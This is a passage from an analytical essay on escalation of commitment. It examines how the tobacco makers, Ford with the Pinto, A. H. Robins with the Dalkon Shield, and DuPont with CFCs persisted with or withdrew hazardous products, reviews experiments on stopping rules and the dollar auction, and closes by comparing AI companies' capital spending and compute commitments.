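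| Philip Morris | In 1961 Helmut Wakeham, the research director, reported that smoke contained at least traces of 42 known carcinogens. In 1963 he warned that emphysema and bronchitis might eventually cause the industry more trouble than lung cancer. | In 1962 Joseph Cullman, the president, told stockholders that there was no clinical proof that smoking caused lung cancer. In 1963 he predicted that research would eventually exonerate cigarettes. |

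The Philip Morris material comes from Richard Kluger's *Ashes to Ashes*, a history of the American cigarette business. Kluger considers Cullman's 1962 remark "calculated wordplay", since there was a great deal of evidence but no final proof. Cullman almost certainly knew of that evidence. He attended Wakeham's monthly seminars, which often touched on health, and asked so many questions that they tended to run to twice the planned 45 minutes. But he could have known what Wakeham thought and disagreed. The table compares scientists' memos with public statements by executives and companies, so it doesn't prove that any one person said something he disbelieved.

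The same difficulty came up in court. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled against the companies in the US government's fraud case. A summary by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids quotes her conclusion that they had falsely denied the health effects of smoking for decades although their own documents recognized a link with disease. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA* (2009), the appeals court upheld most of her order. In a petition to the Supreme Court, R.J. Reynolds (2010) objected that nobody had even alleged that any individual said anything he believed to be false. Altria Group's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2010), from Philip Morris's parent company, asks whether a corporation can intend to defraud if no particular person in it did. The Department of Justice's *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States* notes that the appeals court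 had rejected Altria's claim that it lacked such intent. Dissonance occurs in individuals, so a finding that a company committed fraud does not establish what its executives believed, though courts may have good reasons to treat a company as one mind.

Some tobacco executives may well have believed the industry's denial, at least early on. Edwin Jacobs, a lawyer for the industry, recalled that in 1953 many of its officials thought the charges against cigarettes were unsubstantiated and expected research to disprove them. John Landry, who managed brands at Philip Morris, told a reporter around 1963 that people there expected an acquittal, and that without cigarettes he would probably develop a tic. Both men had an interest in defending the industry. The executives' own smoking adds little evidence that they believed the denial, because many smokers were addicted and, according to Kluger, ambitious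 officials at Philip Morris did well to smoke, or pretend to, to avoid seeming disloyal. Wakeham had never smoked, and Cullman told him that this might make him more objective.

Wakeham's plans for the product are better evidence of what he thought. In a 1961 memo, he proposed a research program to develop a "medically acceptable" cigarette and estimated that lowering the level of carcinogens would take seven to ten years. When the memo came out at a trial in the 1980s, company lawyers argued that nothing in it showed he thought the compounds caused cancer in people. Kluger replies that Wakeham would then have had no reason to ask for a major research effort. Wakeham later explained that he had meant a cigarette the health community would accept as posing minimal risk, and he could have wanted that merely to satisfy critics. But he very probably thought the carcinogens mattered, since he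 proposed spending years on reducing them.

There are also clear signs of concealment. The company's lawyers would not let it claim that filters were safer, because that would have meant admitting that more smoke was more dangerous and would have invited lawsuits. From 1962 Philip Morris gave $25,000 a year to the Sloan-Kettering cancer institute, where Ernst Wynder was publishing damaging research on smoking. James Bowling, Cullman's assistant, wrote in 1964 that the institute had since begun to screen Wynder more strictly before letting him speak in its name, and called the effect "proper and pleasing". Bowling may have been certain that Wynder was wrong, but the industry had promised to help find the truth and was now paying to keep a critic quiet.

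In the late 1990s Philip Morris took different positions with the public and in court on whether smoking causes disease, and the two can't both have been sincere. Lissy Friedman compared the company's website with its statements in lawsuits and found that the website accepted that smoking causes disease, while the company kept to its old position in court.

People can also lie about specific evidence while believing their general case. In the 1980s the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, publicly claimed that a 1981 study of second-hand smoke contained a statistical error. The trial court found that industry consultants had told the institute and two companies that the study was correct and that the institute knew there was no such error. A commentator in the libertarian magazine Reason argues that this does not show that executives privately accepted that second-hand smoke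 causes lung cancer. The argument is right about the executives, but it is hard to see how anyone at the institute who knew the study was correct could have dismissed the risk.

Self-justification in Staw's sense explains little here. Cullman inherited the cigarette business, as did every executive after him, and the industry went on publicly denying the hazard for more than four decades. If managers mainly deny a hazard to defend their own first decision, the denials should have weakened as new executives took over. Each new executive did decide to go on selling, and so had a decision of his own to defend. But the motives in these documents are concerns about lawsuits and future sales, and there is little in them about money already spent. Philip Morris was also buying makers of razors and chewing gum, and by 1963 nearly a fifth of its sales came from outside tobacco. Cullman denied that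 this had anything to do with health, a denial Kluger regards as a transparent untruth. But diversifying would have been prudent even for an executive who thought cigarettes harmless, if he expected customers to believe their doctors' warnings.

### The Ford Pinto

Dennis Gioia coordinated recalls at Ford from 1973 to 1975 and later became a professor of management. In *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (2013, first published in 1992), he explains why he twice voted against recalling the Pinto, a car in which people were burning to death.

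Ford brought out the Pinto in 1970 after about 25 months of development, when the industry average was 43. Managers wanted a car that cost no more than $2,000 and weighed no more than 2,000 pounds. To save time, the company began making the production tools before it had finished testing. Crash tests then showed that the fuel tank often ruptured when another vehicle hit the car from behind at about 31 miles an hour. Of 11 cars tested, 8 had potentially catastrophic ruptures, and the other 3 all had some modification to protect the tank. Ford did not make one possible modification that would have cost $11 a car.

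Ford may have kept a bad design without being swayed by what it had already spent on tooling. Altering the tools would have taken more time and money, which even a manager who ignored past spending would have considered. Gioia mentions other reasons too, including beliefs in the industry that all small cars were unsafe and at Ford that safety did not sell.

He also reproduces a well-known cost-benefit memo, taken from a 1977 article by the journalist Mark Dowie. Fitting an $11 part to 12.5 million vehicles would cost $137 million. The memo put the benefit at $49.5 million, from preventing 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 burn injuries at $67,000 and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700. The calculation covered cars and trucks across Ford's range, so it isn't good evidence of what anyone thought about the Pinto. Still, if the people who wrote the memo believed their own numbers, they had not persuaded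 themselves that the danger was zero, since they had estimated its cost in dollars.

Gioia knew nothing of the crash tests when he took over the recall job. He supervised about 100 active recalls, more than half of them for safety, and kept receiving reports on possible new ones. A few concerned Pintos that had caught fire after low-speed collisions. One report, with photographs of a burned-out car in which several people had died, disturbed him, but he filed it with the rest. Later he saw a burned-out Pinto at a depot where Ford inspected damaged vehicles. He was revolted and put the case up for review. His colleagues wondered why he had bothered, and everyone, including Gioia, voted against a recall.

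After the office learned about the crash tests, it reopened the case. This time the staff compared the Pinto with competing small cars and found that all of them did badly, with the Pinto slightly worse than the rest. They again voted against a recall.

Gioia explains his inaction by what psychologists call a script, a mental template people use to interpret a familiar situation and decide what to do about it. Under his script for recalls, he looked for frequent failures or a traceable cause. The early Pinto reports showed neither, so he passed over them as he did hundreds of others. He had also learned on the job to suppress emotion. In his first months he sometimes woke at night wondering whether he had left someone in danger, but this soon stopped. He recalls seeing no strong ethical side to the decision while at Ford.

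His private conduct supports this account. He owned a Pinto throughout the period and then sold it to his sister. Loyalty to his employer might explain why he drove one, but he would hardly have sold it to her if he had thought it was prone to catching fire.

If Gioia is right, dissonance is not needed to explain the first vote. He had joined Ford two years after the car's launch and had neither designed nor approved it, so he had no earlier decision to justify. He barely noticed the reports, and they did not conflict with a belief he was defending.

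His explanation works less well for the second vote. The crash tests supplied a traceable cause, one of the two signs that were supposed to prompt action under his script, but the office asked whether rival cars were much safer. That may have been a fair question for a recall office with limited resources, but it may also have been motivated reasoning, with the staff looking for a standard the Pinto could meet. By then Gioia and his colleagues had an earlier vote to defend. The first meeting also partly fits Festinger's theory, since Gioia arrived upset and found relief in the agreement of others.

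If Ford had required the office to investigate fully any fatal fire after a slow collision, the staff's response would have helped to separate the explanations. If routine was the obstacle, they would have investigated and probably changed their minds, but if they were protecting the car or their own record, they would have found reasons to exempt the car.

The account also rests on one man's memory about twenty years after the events. Gioia admits that his analysis may look self-serving, and it does clear him of weighing lives against his career. For several years after he began to teach the case, he still thought he had voted correctly. He later decided that he should have done everything he could to get the cars off the road. His belief that he had voted correctly outlasted his job at Ford, which suggests that it was sincere, but he still had his own votes to justify.

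Ford's written records also need to be read with care because the legal office forbade staff to use the words "problem" and "failure", even in service bulletins, and made them write "condition" instead. A historian can't infer from the calm language in these files that the people who wrote them were calm. People at Ford also knew different things. The engineers had test results that Gioia and the rest of the recall office lacked at their first vote, so it would be wrong to assume that Gioia knew everything the company knew.

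Outsiders ended the policy. Dowie accused Ford in his article of knowingly selling dangerous cars, and early in 1978 a jury awarded a burn victim $125 million in punitive damages, later cut to $6.6 million. That summer federal regulators declared the car defective, and Ford recalled the 1971 to 1976 models. An Indiana grand jury indicted the company for reckless homicide after three teenagers died in a Pinto in August 1978, but the trial jury acquitted Ford.

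### The Dalkon Shield

The Dalkon Shield was a plastic intrauterine device (IUD) that doctors placed in the womb to prevent pregnancy. A. H. Robins, a drug company, began selling it across the United States in January 1971. The fullest account here of the firm's conduct is the Supreme Court of Kansas's opinion in *Tetuan v. AH Robins Co* (1987), on Robins's appeal of a verdict for Loretta Tetuan. Tetuan had received a Shield in 1971 and lost her womb and ovaries to an infection in 1980. The jury awarded her $9.2 million, most of it in punitive damages. When a court decides whether the evidence supports a verdict, it reads that evidence in the light most favorable to the party that won at trial, so the opinion presents Robins's conduct from Tetuan's side.

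Robins bought the rights to the Dalkon Shield on June 12, 1970, for cash, royalties and consulting jobs for two of the inventors. Each Shield cost about 30 cents to make and sold for $4.35. Robins had sold more than two million by February 1973, which at those prices would have brought in roughly $8 million above production costs.

Robins received some of the bad news about the Dalkon Shield before buying it. Hugh Davis, one of the device's developers, had claimed in a published study that only 1.1 percent of users became pregnant each year. Three days before the deal, a Robins employee filed a memo on a visit to Davis, and the data in it implied a rate of at least 5.3 percent. Robins bought the Shield anyway and based its advertising on the 1.1 percent figure. Dissonance caused by the purchase can't explain why the firm disregarded this earlier warning, unless its managers had already decided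 to buy.

The warning about infection came on June 29, 1970, seventeen days after the purchase and before Robins had sold any Shields nationally. The Shield's string was made of hundreds of fine filaments in a nylon sheath, open at both ends. A Robins coordinator reported that the string was said to have a "wicking" tendency, meaning that it could draw fluid, and bacteria with it, up into the womb. In 1971 Wayne Crowder, a quality control supervisor at the subsidiary that assembled the device, put one end of a string in a beaker of water and a few hours later squeezed water out of the other end. He proposed sealing the ends with heat. The subsidiary's president answered that this would cost too much and that Robins would accept no changes to production.

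From June 1972, doctors reported that some women who became pregnant with the Shield in place had miscarried with severe infections. Thad Earl, one of the developers, described six pregnancies. He removed the device from one woman, who carried her baby to term. The other five women miscarried and became infected. In March 1973, according to EBSCO, an Arizona woman who had become pregnant while wearing a Shield died of such an infection. A Robins report of August 1974 describes Earl's cases as "inadvertently overlooked until the other day".

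Robins's file of infected miscarriages held 250 cases for the Shield and 39 for all other IUDs. This gap may overstate the difference in risk, because doctors would naturally write to Robins about its own product, and by September 1972 four out of five doctors who fitted IUDs were fitting Shields. A 1976 study by the federal Center for Disease Control provides firmer evidence. It found that the risk of pelvic infection was three times as high with the Shield as with other IUDs.

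The memos of Ellen Preston, a doctor at Robins, show how hard it is to tell belief from concealment. In April 1973 she wrote to a colleague that she saw no reason why the Shield should cause more pelvic infections than other IUDs, and that doctors who thought it did had sent her no documentation. The memo was internal, so she had no public to reassure and may have meant it. But the same year she declined to fund an analysis of data on the Shield, which may have concerned pregnancies rather than infections, because she expected the results to be unfavorable. By late 1974 she had evidently changed her mind about the string, writing that heat-sealing it would have been a good idea four years earlier.

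Much of the other evidence points to concealment. Robins began looking for a replacement string in 1972. In February 1974 it invited doctors to a conference on infected miscarriages but did not mention the wicking, the search for a new string or Earl's cases. Roger Tuttle, a company lawyer, advised that taking the Shield off the market would amount to a "confession of liability". He later testified that in February 1975 his superior ordered him to have documents about wicking destroyed, and that hundreds went into a furnace. Tuttle did not see the burning. He secretly kept copies of some of the documents. The surviving records therefore probably make Robins look better than the full set would have.

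W. L. Zimmer, who had been president of Robins when it bought the Shield and was still a director, testified at Tetuan's trial in 1985 that the device was safe and effective. He had approved the purchase and could have come to believe in it, as self-justification predicts. But any admission would have strengthened thousands of possible claims against the company, and Tuttle's superior had told Tuttle that Zimmer knew about the destruction of documents. Zimmer's testimony is therefore very weak evidence of what he believed.

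American sales of the Dalkon Shield ended in June 1974, when the FDA asked Robins to suspend them. Multinational Monitor reports that the FDA counted 248 women in the United States who had infected miscarriages linked to the device. Robins kept selling it overseas for a time, as Upjohn did with Panalba, and did not offer until October 1984 to pay for removing Shields still in use.

### DuPont and CFCs

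Of the four firms, only DuPont announced the end of its own product. CFCs, which it sold under the name Freon, cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and cleaned electronics. Their inventor, Thomas Midgley, publicly inhaled some in 1930 and blew out a candle to show that they were safe (Multinational Monitor, 1990). CFCs were safe to handle, but they destroyed ozone about fifteen miles up.

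In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. A DuPont vice president dismissed the idea before Congress as speculation, and company officials promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces what happened over the next fourteen years.

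| | Evidence | Substitutes | Regulation | DuPont's position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1974–1979 | A theory, disputed | Research under way | The US restricts CFCs in aerosols | Wait for more research |
| Early 1980s | Predicted ozone loss falls to 2–4% | Several identified, all too toxic or too costly | Threat recedes | Resist limits and stop funding work on substitutes |
| 1986 | A hole over Antarctica, cause unknown | About five years away, given incentives | Strict American rules look likely | Support worldwide limits |
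| March 1988 | Measured losses over the northern hemisphere | Still about five years away | A treaty to halve production | Phase CFCs out completely |

Early in March 1988, Du Pont's chairman, Richard Heckert, refused a request from three senators to stop producing CFCs. An international panel then reported ozone losses of up to 3 percent over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. About three weeks after his refusal, Heckert announced a complete phase-out. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* put the company's CFC sales at $600 million a year, about a quarter of the world's supply.

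DuPont attributed the decision to science alone. One of its managers told Congress that nobody had discussed its financial effect that week. Maxwell and Briscoe think the important choice came earlier, in 1986, and that money had a good deal to do with it. American restrictions on aerosols had left the industry with too much capacity, so the two main CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few firms had the skill to make them. But no customer would pay that price while CFCs remained legal, so DuPont needed regulation to create the market.

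Customers could also afford the higher price. For a hypothetical $500 refrigerator containing $1 of CFCs, a substitute costing five to ten times as much would add $4 to $9 to the price, or less than 2 percent.

The sequence of events shows roughly what each factor contributed. Substitutes alone weren't enough, because DuPont's chemists had found several by 1980 and the company then shelved the work. Regulation had more effect, since DuPont changed course in 1986 when it expected strict American rules, before anyone had shown what caused the Antarctic hole. New evidence probably set the date of the phase-out, since little else changed in those three weeks of March 1988. But the evidence may have worked partly through regulation, because DuPont officials recognized that the panel's findings would soon bring a tighter timetable.

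There is little sign that DuPont hid what it knew. In June 1986 two of its scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, ran models showing that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. In September DuPont published a statement that conceded much the same and called for limits on worldwide emissions, while maintaining that current levels posed no immediate hazard. Before that, official estimates of ozone loss had been falling, so a DuPont manager could have doubted the danger in 1983 without deceiving himself. However, Maxwell and Briscoe relied partly on DuPont officials who volunteered their time, and a plaintiff's lawyer with access to the files might have found more. McFarland was on the 1988 panel, so at least one employee probably had some idea of its findings when Heckert wrote his refusal.

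DuPont's emphasis changed with its interests. It stressed scientific uncertainty while it was defending CFCs, then the danger of delay once it had committed to substitutes. Some of those substitutes also harmed ozone, and DuPont then defended them against environmental groups that wanted them banned. According to the Cry Wolf Project, DuPont testified in January 1990 that moving the CFC phase-out forward to 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption". The following year its executives were urging regulators to speed up the phase-out. These shifts are consistent with both motivated reasoning and ordinary lobbying.

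DuPont's exit from CFCs shows that a large commitment does not always lead to escalation. Heckert even reversed a position he had taken publicly three weeks earlier, which a manager intent on looking consistent would have avoided. But CFCs had little profit left in them and their substitutes promised more, so an owner who cared only about future earnings would have done the same. The case doesn't show what DuPont would have done if CFCs had been as profitable as cigarettes.

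### Delusion or deception

Barbara Freese, an environmental lawyer, became interested in corporate denial when she cross-examined coal industry witnesses who disputed climate science. Her book *Industrial-Strength Denial* (2020) covers eight campaigns, from the slave trade to fossil fuels, including tobacco, unsafe cars and CFCs. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *A More Muscular Government?* describes her view that "moral and cognitive blinders" allow ordinary people to deny plain facts. The University of California Press' *Industrial-Strength Denial* page lists tribalism, power, anonymity, market ideology and money among the causes. Freese also blames the corporation itself, which lets people do great harm by accident and makes it hard for them to feel responsible.

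Freese doesn't claim that all the deniers were sincere. In an interview, Corporate Crime Reporter's *Barbara Freese on Industrial Strength Denial*, she describes an impulse "to deceive and rationalize", and says she thinks the slave traders were lying while their protectors were at the very least in denial. She argues that deception and rationalization go together, and that most people would rather believe that their society, and their part in it, is just.

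Historians of tobacco put more weight on calculation. Brandt describes executives who hired professionals in 1953 to manufacture doubt, and Kluger repeatedly contrasts what Philip Morris knew with what its lawyers allowed it to admit. Executives who thought cigarettes harmless would also have hired a public relations firm, so the 1953 plan doesn't prove that they knew otherwise. The payments that helped to restrain Wynder, the false complaint about the 1981 study, and a website that contradicted the company's own lawyers came later and are harder to explain as sincere belief. The historians have the better case from the 1960s onwards, while Freese's reading fits best in the early 1950s, when some executives could still find respectable doctors who agreed with them.

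Freese's point about the corporate form applies most clearly to Ford, where different people held the knowledge, authority and responsibility. But Gioia's explanation relies less on psychology than hers. His office's way of sorting cases had already screened out the first reports, so he did not have to rationalize them.

None of the four cases isolates the effect of money already spent, because every firm also had future profits, lawsuits or both at stake, and no record compares managers who had spent a lot with those who had spent little. The table therefore scores only explanations that can be assessed from the records. "Rational persistence" means continuing because it was in the firm's financial interest, with a roughly accurate view of the danger. The scores rate the strength of the evidence for each explanation, and a case can score highly on several explanations because different people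 in the same firm behaved differently.

| | Sincere belief | Concealment | Routine | Rational persistence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cigarettes | Moderate for some executives in the 1950s, weak later | Strong | Weak | Strong: high sales and fear of lawsuits |
| Ford Pinto | Strong for Gioia, unknown for the designers | Moderate: critics accused Ford of stonewalling, mostly after Gioia had left | Strong for the first vote, moderate for the second; one witness | Moderate: Ford rejected an $11 part partly on cost |
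| Dalkon Shield | Weak, apart from Preston's memo of April 1973 | Strong | Weak: Robins called Earl's reports "overlooked" | Moderate: high margins and fear of a "confession of liability" |
| CFCs | Moderate until 1986 | Weak, but no court opened the files | Weak | Strong, and it also explains the withdrawal |

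## Experiments on what makes decision makers withdraw

Experimenters have looked for changes inside a firm that would make its managers give up a failing project sooner, rather than wait for regulators to step in, as Ford and Robins did. Nearly all of them studied projects that were losing the company's own money, so their remedies may not work on a product that is profitable but dangerous.

### Targets and accountability

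In a 1992 experiment, Staw and the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson compared several remedies. They favored three: setting minimum targets in advance and changing course if the project missed them, making failure less threatening, and judging people on how they decided instead of how the decision turned out. Researchers call the last one process accountability. A manager whose superiors judge her by results may feel that she can save her reputation only by turning the project around. If they judge her reasoning, she can also save it by withdrawing for good reasons.

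Some executives have tried to make failure less threatening. Biyalogorsky and colleagues mention a former head of Eastman Kodak who considered a product team successful if it rightly stopped investing, and called one such project "the world's fastest failure."

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tried to replicate the accountability result in 2021. According to *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, they followed the original materials and procedure as closely as possible and did not find the effect. They then ran a second experiment that put more pressure on participants to account for themselves. The catalogue records the replication as failed, and it lists no attempt to replicate the results for the other two remedies.

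Accountability may take time to make decision makers withdraw. Moser, Wolff and Soucek, in *Process Accountability as a De-Escalation Technique*, had students play a manager at a chemical company who was mentoring a trainee. At each of eight stages, the students could read new reports on the trainee, most of them bad, and then keep, dismiss or transfer him. Some expected to explain their decision process to a committee of experts. This accountability made students more willing to give up on the trainee, but mainly in the later stages. Its effect on how balanced their choice of reports was started strong and then faded. The analysis covered only 76 students in three groups, a small sample for testing how an effect changes over time.

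Moser and colleagues explain the delay this way. People who must justify a decision want more information, and they can get it only by keeping the trainee on. Managers of a dangerous product may likewise say that they must keep selling it to learn more. But the firm could suspend sales while it investigated, because researchers can study liver disease in people who have already used the solvent.

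### Who sets the stopping rule

In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) tested five decision aids on senior executives deciding whether to drop a failing new product. The case was similar to the emissions valve case that Biyalogorsky's team later used. Between 45 and 100 percent of the executives kept the product, depending on the condition, compared with 14 of 41 (34 percent) in a control condition.

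Giving executives better information or having them choose their own stopping rule at the launch did little to reduce persistence. Committing them at the launch to a predetermined rule worked better, and bringing in a new decision maker for the second decision worked slightly better still. But no aid reduced persistence to the level of the control condition.

Who sets the rule might matter. People who are optimistic about a product may set a limit they never expect to reach. At the launch of the solvent, managers who were sure it was safe might have promised to withdraw it if it caused 20 extra deaths per 100,000 users. The hospital study found 5, so they would have kept selling. A toxicologist with no stake in the factory might have set the limit at 2. People may also feel free to change a rule they wrote themselves, but they would need permission to break someone else's. Some of the executives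 ignored their own rule.

The comparison doesn't show which reason is right, because the rules executives write may differ from fixed ones in how strict they are, as well as in who wrote them. A researcher could separate these effects by giving each executive a rule written by another executive. If lenient limits are the problem, these rules would fail as often as the ones executives write for themselves. The result would matter to any firm that writes its own stopping rules, as some AI companies have.

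How a firm describes a project at the start may also affect whether people stop. In *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017) presented the initial information in a real options format, which treats a project as a first investment with a later choice to expand or stop. In this format, the solvent firm might have planned to build a small plant, wait for a study of users' livers, and expand only if the result was good. People who had assessed a project this way took bad news about the key event more seriously than newcomers did and were less likely to persist. The researchers therefore recommend keeping the original decision maker in such cases. This remedy depends on someone anticipating the hazard, and the directors who approved the solvent factory had no reason to name liver disease as the event to watch.

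### Handing the decision to someone else

In 1987, Staw and Jerry Ross advised companies to change decision makers partway through a project and to reassure a capable manager whose project was failing that the original decision had been sound. Dunegan and colleagues tested both recommendations on 123 employees of an international engineering firm, all with managerial experience.

The employees imagined running a division that had set aside $100,000 to win a client. It had spent $60,000, and the client now seemed likely to buy from a competitor. Spending the remaining $40,000 gave a 20 percent chance of recovering the full $100,000, so on average it would bring back only $20,000. Half the employees read that they had approved the spending themselves, and half that a predecessor had. Each employee also read that whoever approved it had shown either good or poor judgment.

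| Chose to spend the remaining $40,000 | Told the judgment was good | Told the judgment was poor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had approved the spending | 21 of 31 (68%) | 9 of 29 (31%) |
| Had inherited it | 11 of 28 (39%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Changing the manager made little difference by itself. Overall, 50 percent of those who had approved the spending continued, compared with 45 percent of those who had inherited it. Among people who had approved the spending, those told they had judged well were more than twice as likely to continue, the opposite of the effect Staw and Ross intended such reassurance to have. Dunegan and his co-authors conclude that a firm should keep the original manager and present disappointing results in a negative light.

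That advice goes further than the experiment supports. Praising a manager's past judgment differs from promising that withdrawal won't harm her career, and the researchers didn't test such a promise. They also worded the options differently, so that reassured employees could "save" $40,000 by stopping while criticized employees had to "accept a loss" of $60,000. Everyone in the experiment had accurate figures, whereas a manager who expects blame may withhold bad news.

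*Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) examines a commercial bank's internal reports. Loan officers did not report bad news that reflected poorly on their own ability. The bank routinely moved officers to new borrowers, however, and when officers expected a move, their reports became more accurate and contained more bad news. Officers' careers suffered less if they reported a problem themselves than if their successors exposed it.

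Reassignment can also make reports less honest. *Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) found that closer monitoring and a change of decision maker both reduced escalation in commercial lending. But some lenders resisted downgrading a borrower's risk rating when the bank might step in, and escalated their commitment to those borrowers. McNamara and his co-authors call this "intervention avoidance."

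The two banks' results may differ because they reassigned officers for different reasons. An officer can't delay a routine rotation by rating his borrowers favorably, but he may be able to delay an intervention that depends on the rating. If the solvent firm took a product away from its manager whenever he rated the hazard as serious, he would have a reason to rate it as moderate even if he thought it was serious. A low rating would then be poor evidence that he believed the solvent was safe. The firm could avoid this by changing managers on a fixed schedule or having someone else rate the hazard.

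Schultze and Schulz-Hardt's mixed 2022 results don't settle how much changing the decision maker helps, and a successor who already likes the project may be no more impartial than the person they replace. Biyalogorsky and his co-authors recommend choosing a successor with no prior beliefs about the project. In a small industry, most people who know enough to run a business that sells a solvent will already have an opinion of it.

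### Bidding more than a prize is worth

Some firms persist because they are competing with a rival and will get nothing for their spending if they lose. Researchers study this with the dollar auction, which the economist Martin Shubik described in 1971. The highest bidder wins a sum of money, but the second-highest bidder must also pay her bid and gets nothing.

Suppose Ann and Ben are bidding for $10, and each bid is $1 above the last.

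| Ben's leading bid | Ann's last bid | Ann's result if she stops | Ann's result if she outbids Ben and he stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 | $4 | loses $4 | gains $4 |
| $10 | $9 | loses $9 | loses $1 |
| $20 | $19 | loses $19 | loses $11 |

Each time Ann outbids Ben, she adds $2 to what she must pay and could win $10. If she plans only one more bid, it is worthwhile whenever she thinks he is more than 20 percent likely to stop. Ben can reason in the same way, and by the last row they would pay $39 between them for a $10 prize. This can happen even if neither is influenced by what they have already spent, so high bids in this auction don't prove a sunk-cost effect.

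In *Competitive Escalation and Interventions*, Hafenbrädl and Woike ran the auction for real money, with groups of four bidding for 10 Swiss francs. They tested several ways of preparing people for it.

| Participants and preparation | Groups that bid above 10 francs |
| --- | --- |
| Students, none | 6 of 7 |
| Students who had first played an ordinary auction, in which only the winner pays | 5 of 7 |
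| Students who had set themselves a limit | 5 of 7 |
| Students who had seen what earlier groups lost | 1 of 7 |
| Students playing a second time | 1 of 7 |
| Executives, none | 4 of 7 |
| Executives playing a second time | 3 of 7 |

The limits failed, though nearly all were sensible. Of the 28 students who set one, 24 chose 10 francs or less, but 11 bid past their limit despite a warning on the screen. One of these auctions reached 111 francs. In a second experiment, 193 people played online for 50 cents against a computer. Some first imagined having bid 48 cents and seeing their rival bid 50, but this did not make them stop sooner.

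Seven groups per condition is very few, so Hafenbrädl and Woike ran a third experiment with 1,001 people. Across the three experiments, people bid less if they had already played the same kind of game or had seen how much others lost, but not if they had set themselves a limit. Hafenbrädl and Woike think that people who set a limit calmly can't foresee how much they will want to win once the bidding starts. This may be part of the reason, but the executives in the 1997 study also gained little from their own stopping rules, and they weren't in a bidding war. Simonson and Staw's more hopeful result for minimum targets therefore seems to be weak support for letting a firm set its own targets.

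### When withdrawal costs the firm money

In most of these experiments, people who withdrew did better for themselves or their company. But the solvent firm would give up $440 million by selling its factory. Unless expected claims exceeded that amount, a new manager who judged the firm's finances perfectly would keep the factory open, and a stopping rule based on profit would not take effect. To protect users, the rule would have to be based on harm, for example by ending sales once two independent studies had found extra deaths. The firm would also have to give someone the authority to enforce the rule even if it lost money by doing so.

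Showing managers what happened to other firms could even backfire. The students who saw earlier results learned that nearly all the bidders who had persisted lost money. Managers would learn from Robins that persistence can bring thousands of claims, but from cigarettes that a firm can deny a hazard and stay profitable for decades.

The effect of process accountability depends on who will hear the explanation. A manager will prepare a different case for the sales director than for toxicologists or people who use the solvent. Armstrong's role-plays support this, since far fewer groups tried to block the ban on Panalba when the board had a duty to customers as well as stockholders.

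A firm could also reduce what its decision makers lose when they withdraw a product. It could promise the solvent manager her bonus whether or not the product stays on sale, and have an outside laboratory count the deaths so that she couldn't delay the decision by rating the hazard as moderate. Both measures are cheap compared with the factory. But the owners would still be $440 million worse off without the solvent, and they appoint the board, which could cancel both measures. A regulator or a court could enforce a stopping rule that the owners can't cancel, or make them liable for enough of the harm that they would want to withdraw the solvent.

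Withdrawing a product also differs from dropping out of the dollar auction, which ends the losses for both bidders. If the solvent firm withdraws, a competitor may sell the same solvent to the same customers, leaving them in as much danger as before. A manager can then argue, perhaps correctly, that withdrawing would cost the firm its profits and save nobody. A limit on every producer, like the treaty to halve CFC production, would remove that argument.

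## AI companies' capital commitments compared with the conditions for escalation

Like the solvent firm, AI companies are putting large sums into products that some people, including some of the companies' founders, consider dangerous. Their concerns include people misusing AI models, models acting in ways their developers never intended, and humans losing control of them. Whether the research on escalation applies depends partly on how much of the money is sunk, which is far less than the headline figures.

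### What the companies have spent and promised

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta spend the most, building data centers to run their own AI models and to rent out computing capacity ("compute"). The October forecasts in the table come from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), and the nine-month figures from a Turkish news article, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026).

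| Capital spending (billions of dollars) | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October | Spent by the end of September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 175.7 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 132 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 | about 106 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | 83.1 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–740 | 496.7 |

Fitzgerald puts the nine-month total higher, at over $515 billion, perhaps because he counts some leased equipment. Both totals cover all the firms' property and equipment, some of which is not for AI.

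Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, owns few data centers and rents most of its capacity. Listing its shares on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026 required it to publish a prospectus describing its contracts. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), the version filed on November 10 reports $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045.

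IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites two other totals for Anthropic. Reuters reported at least $518 billion over a decade in September, based on a confidential draft, and MarketWatch estimated up to $807 billion in October. MarketWatch's figure mixes firm commitments with spending that might never happen. Adding Anthropic's commitments to the cloud companies' capital spending would count some money twice, because Anthropic has agreed to rent part of the capacity that Google and Amazon are building.

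Much less is public about OpenAI. It has filed confidentially for a stock market listing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), so outsiders can't examine its contracts in the same way. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) repeats a Reuters report that OpenAI told investors its annualized revenue had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of 2026. The Reuters report relies on one unnamed source, and OpenAI declined to comment.

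Anthropic's third-quarter results are unaudited, as quarterly results in the United States usually are. The contract totals are less certain than the figures for past spending because they depend on what counts as a commitment.

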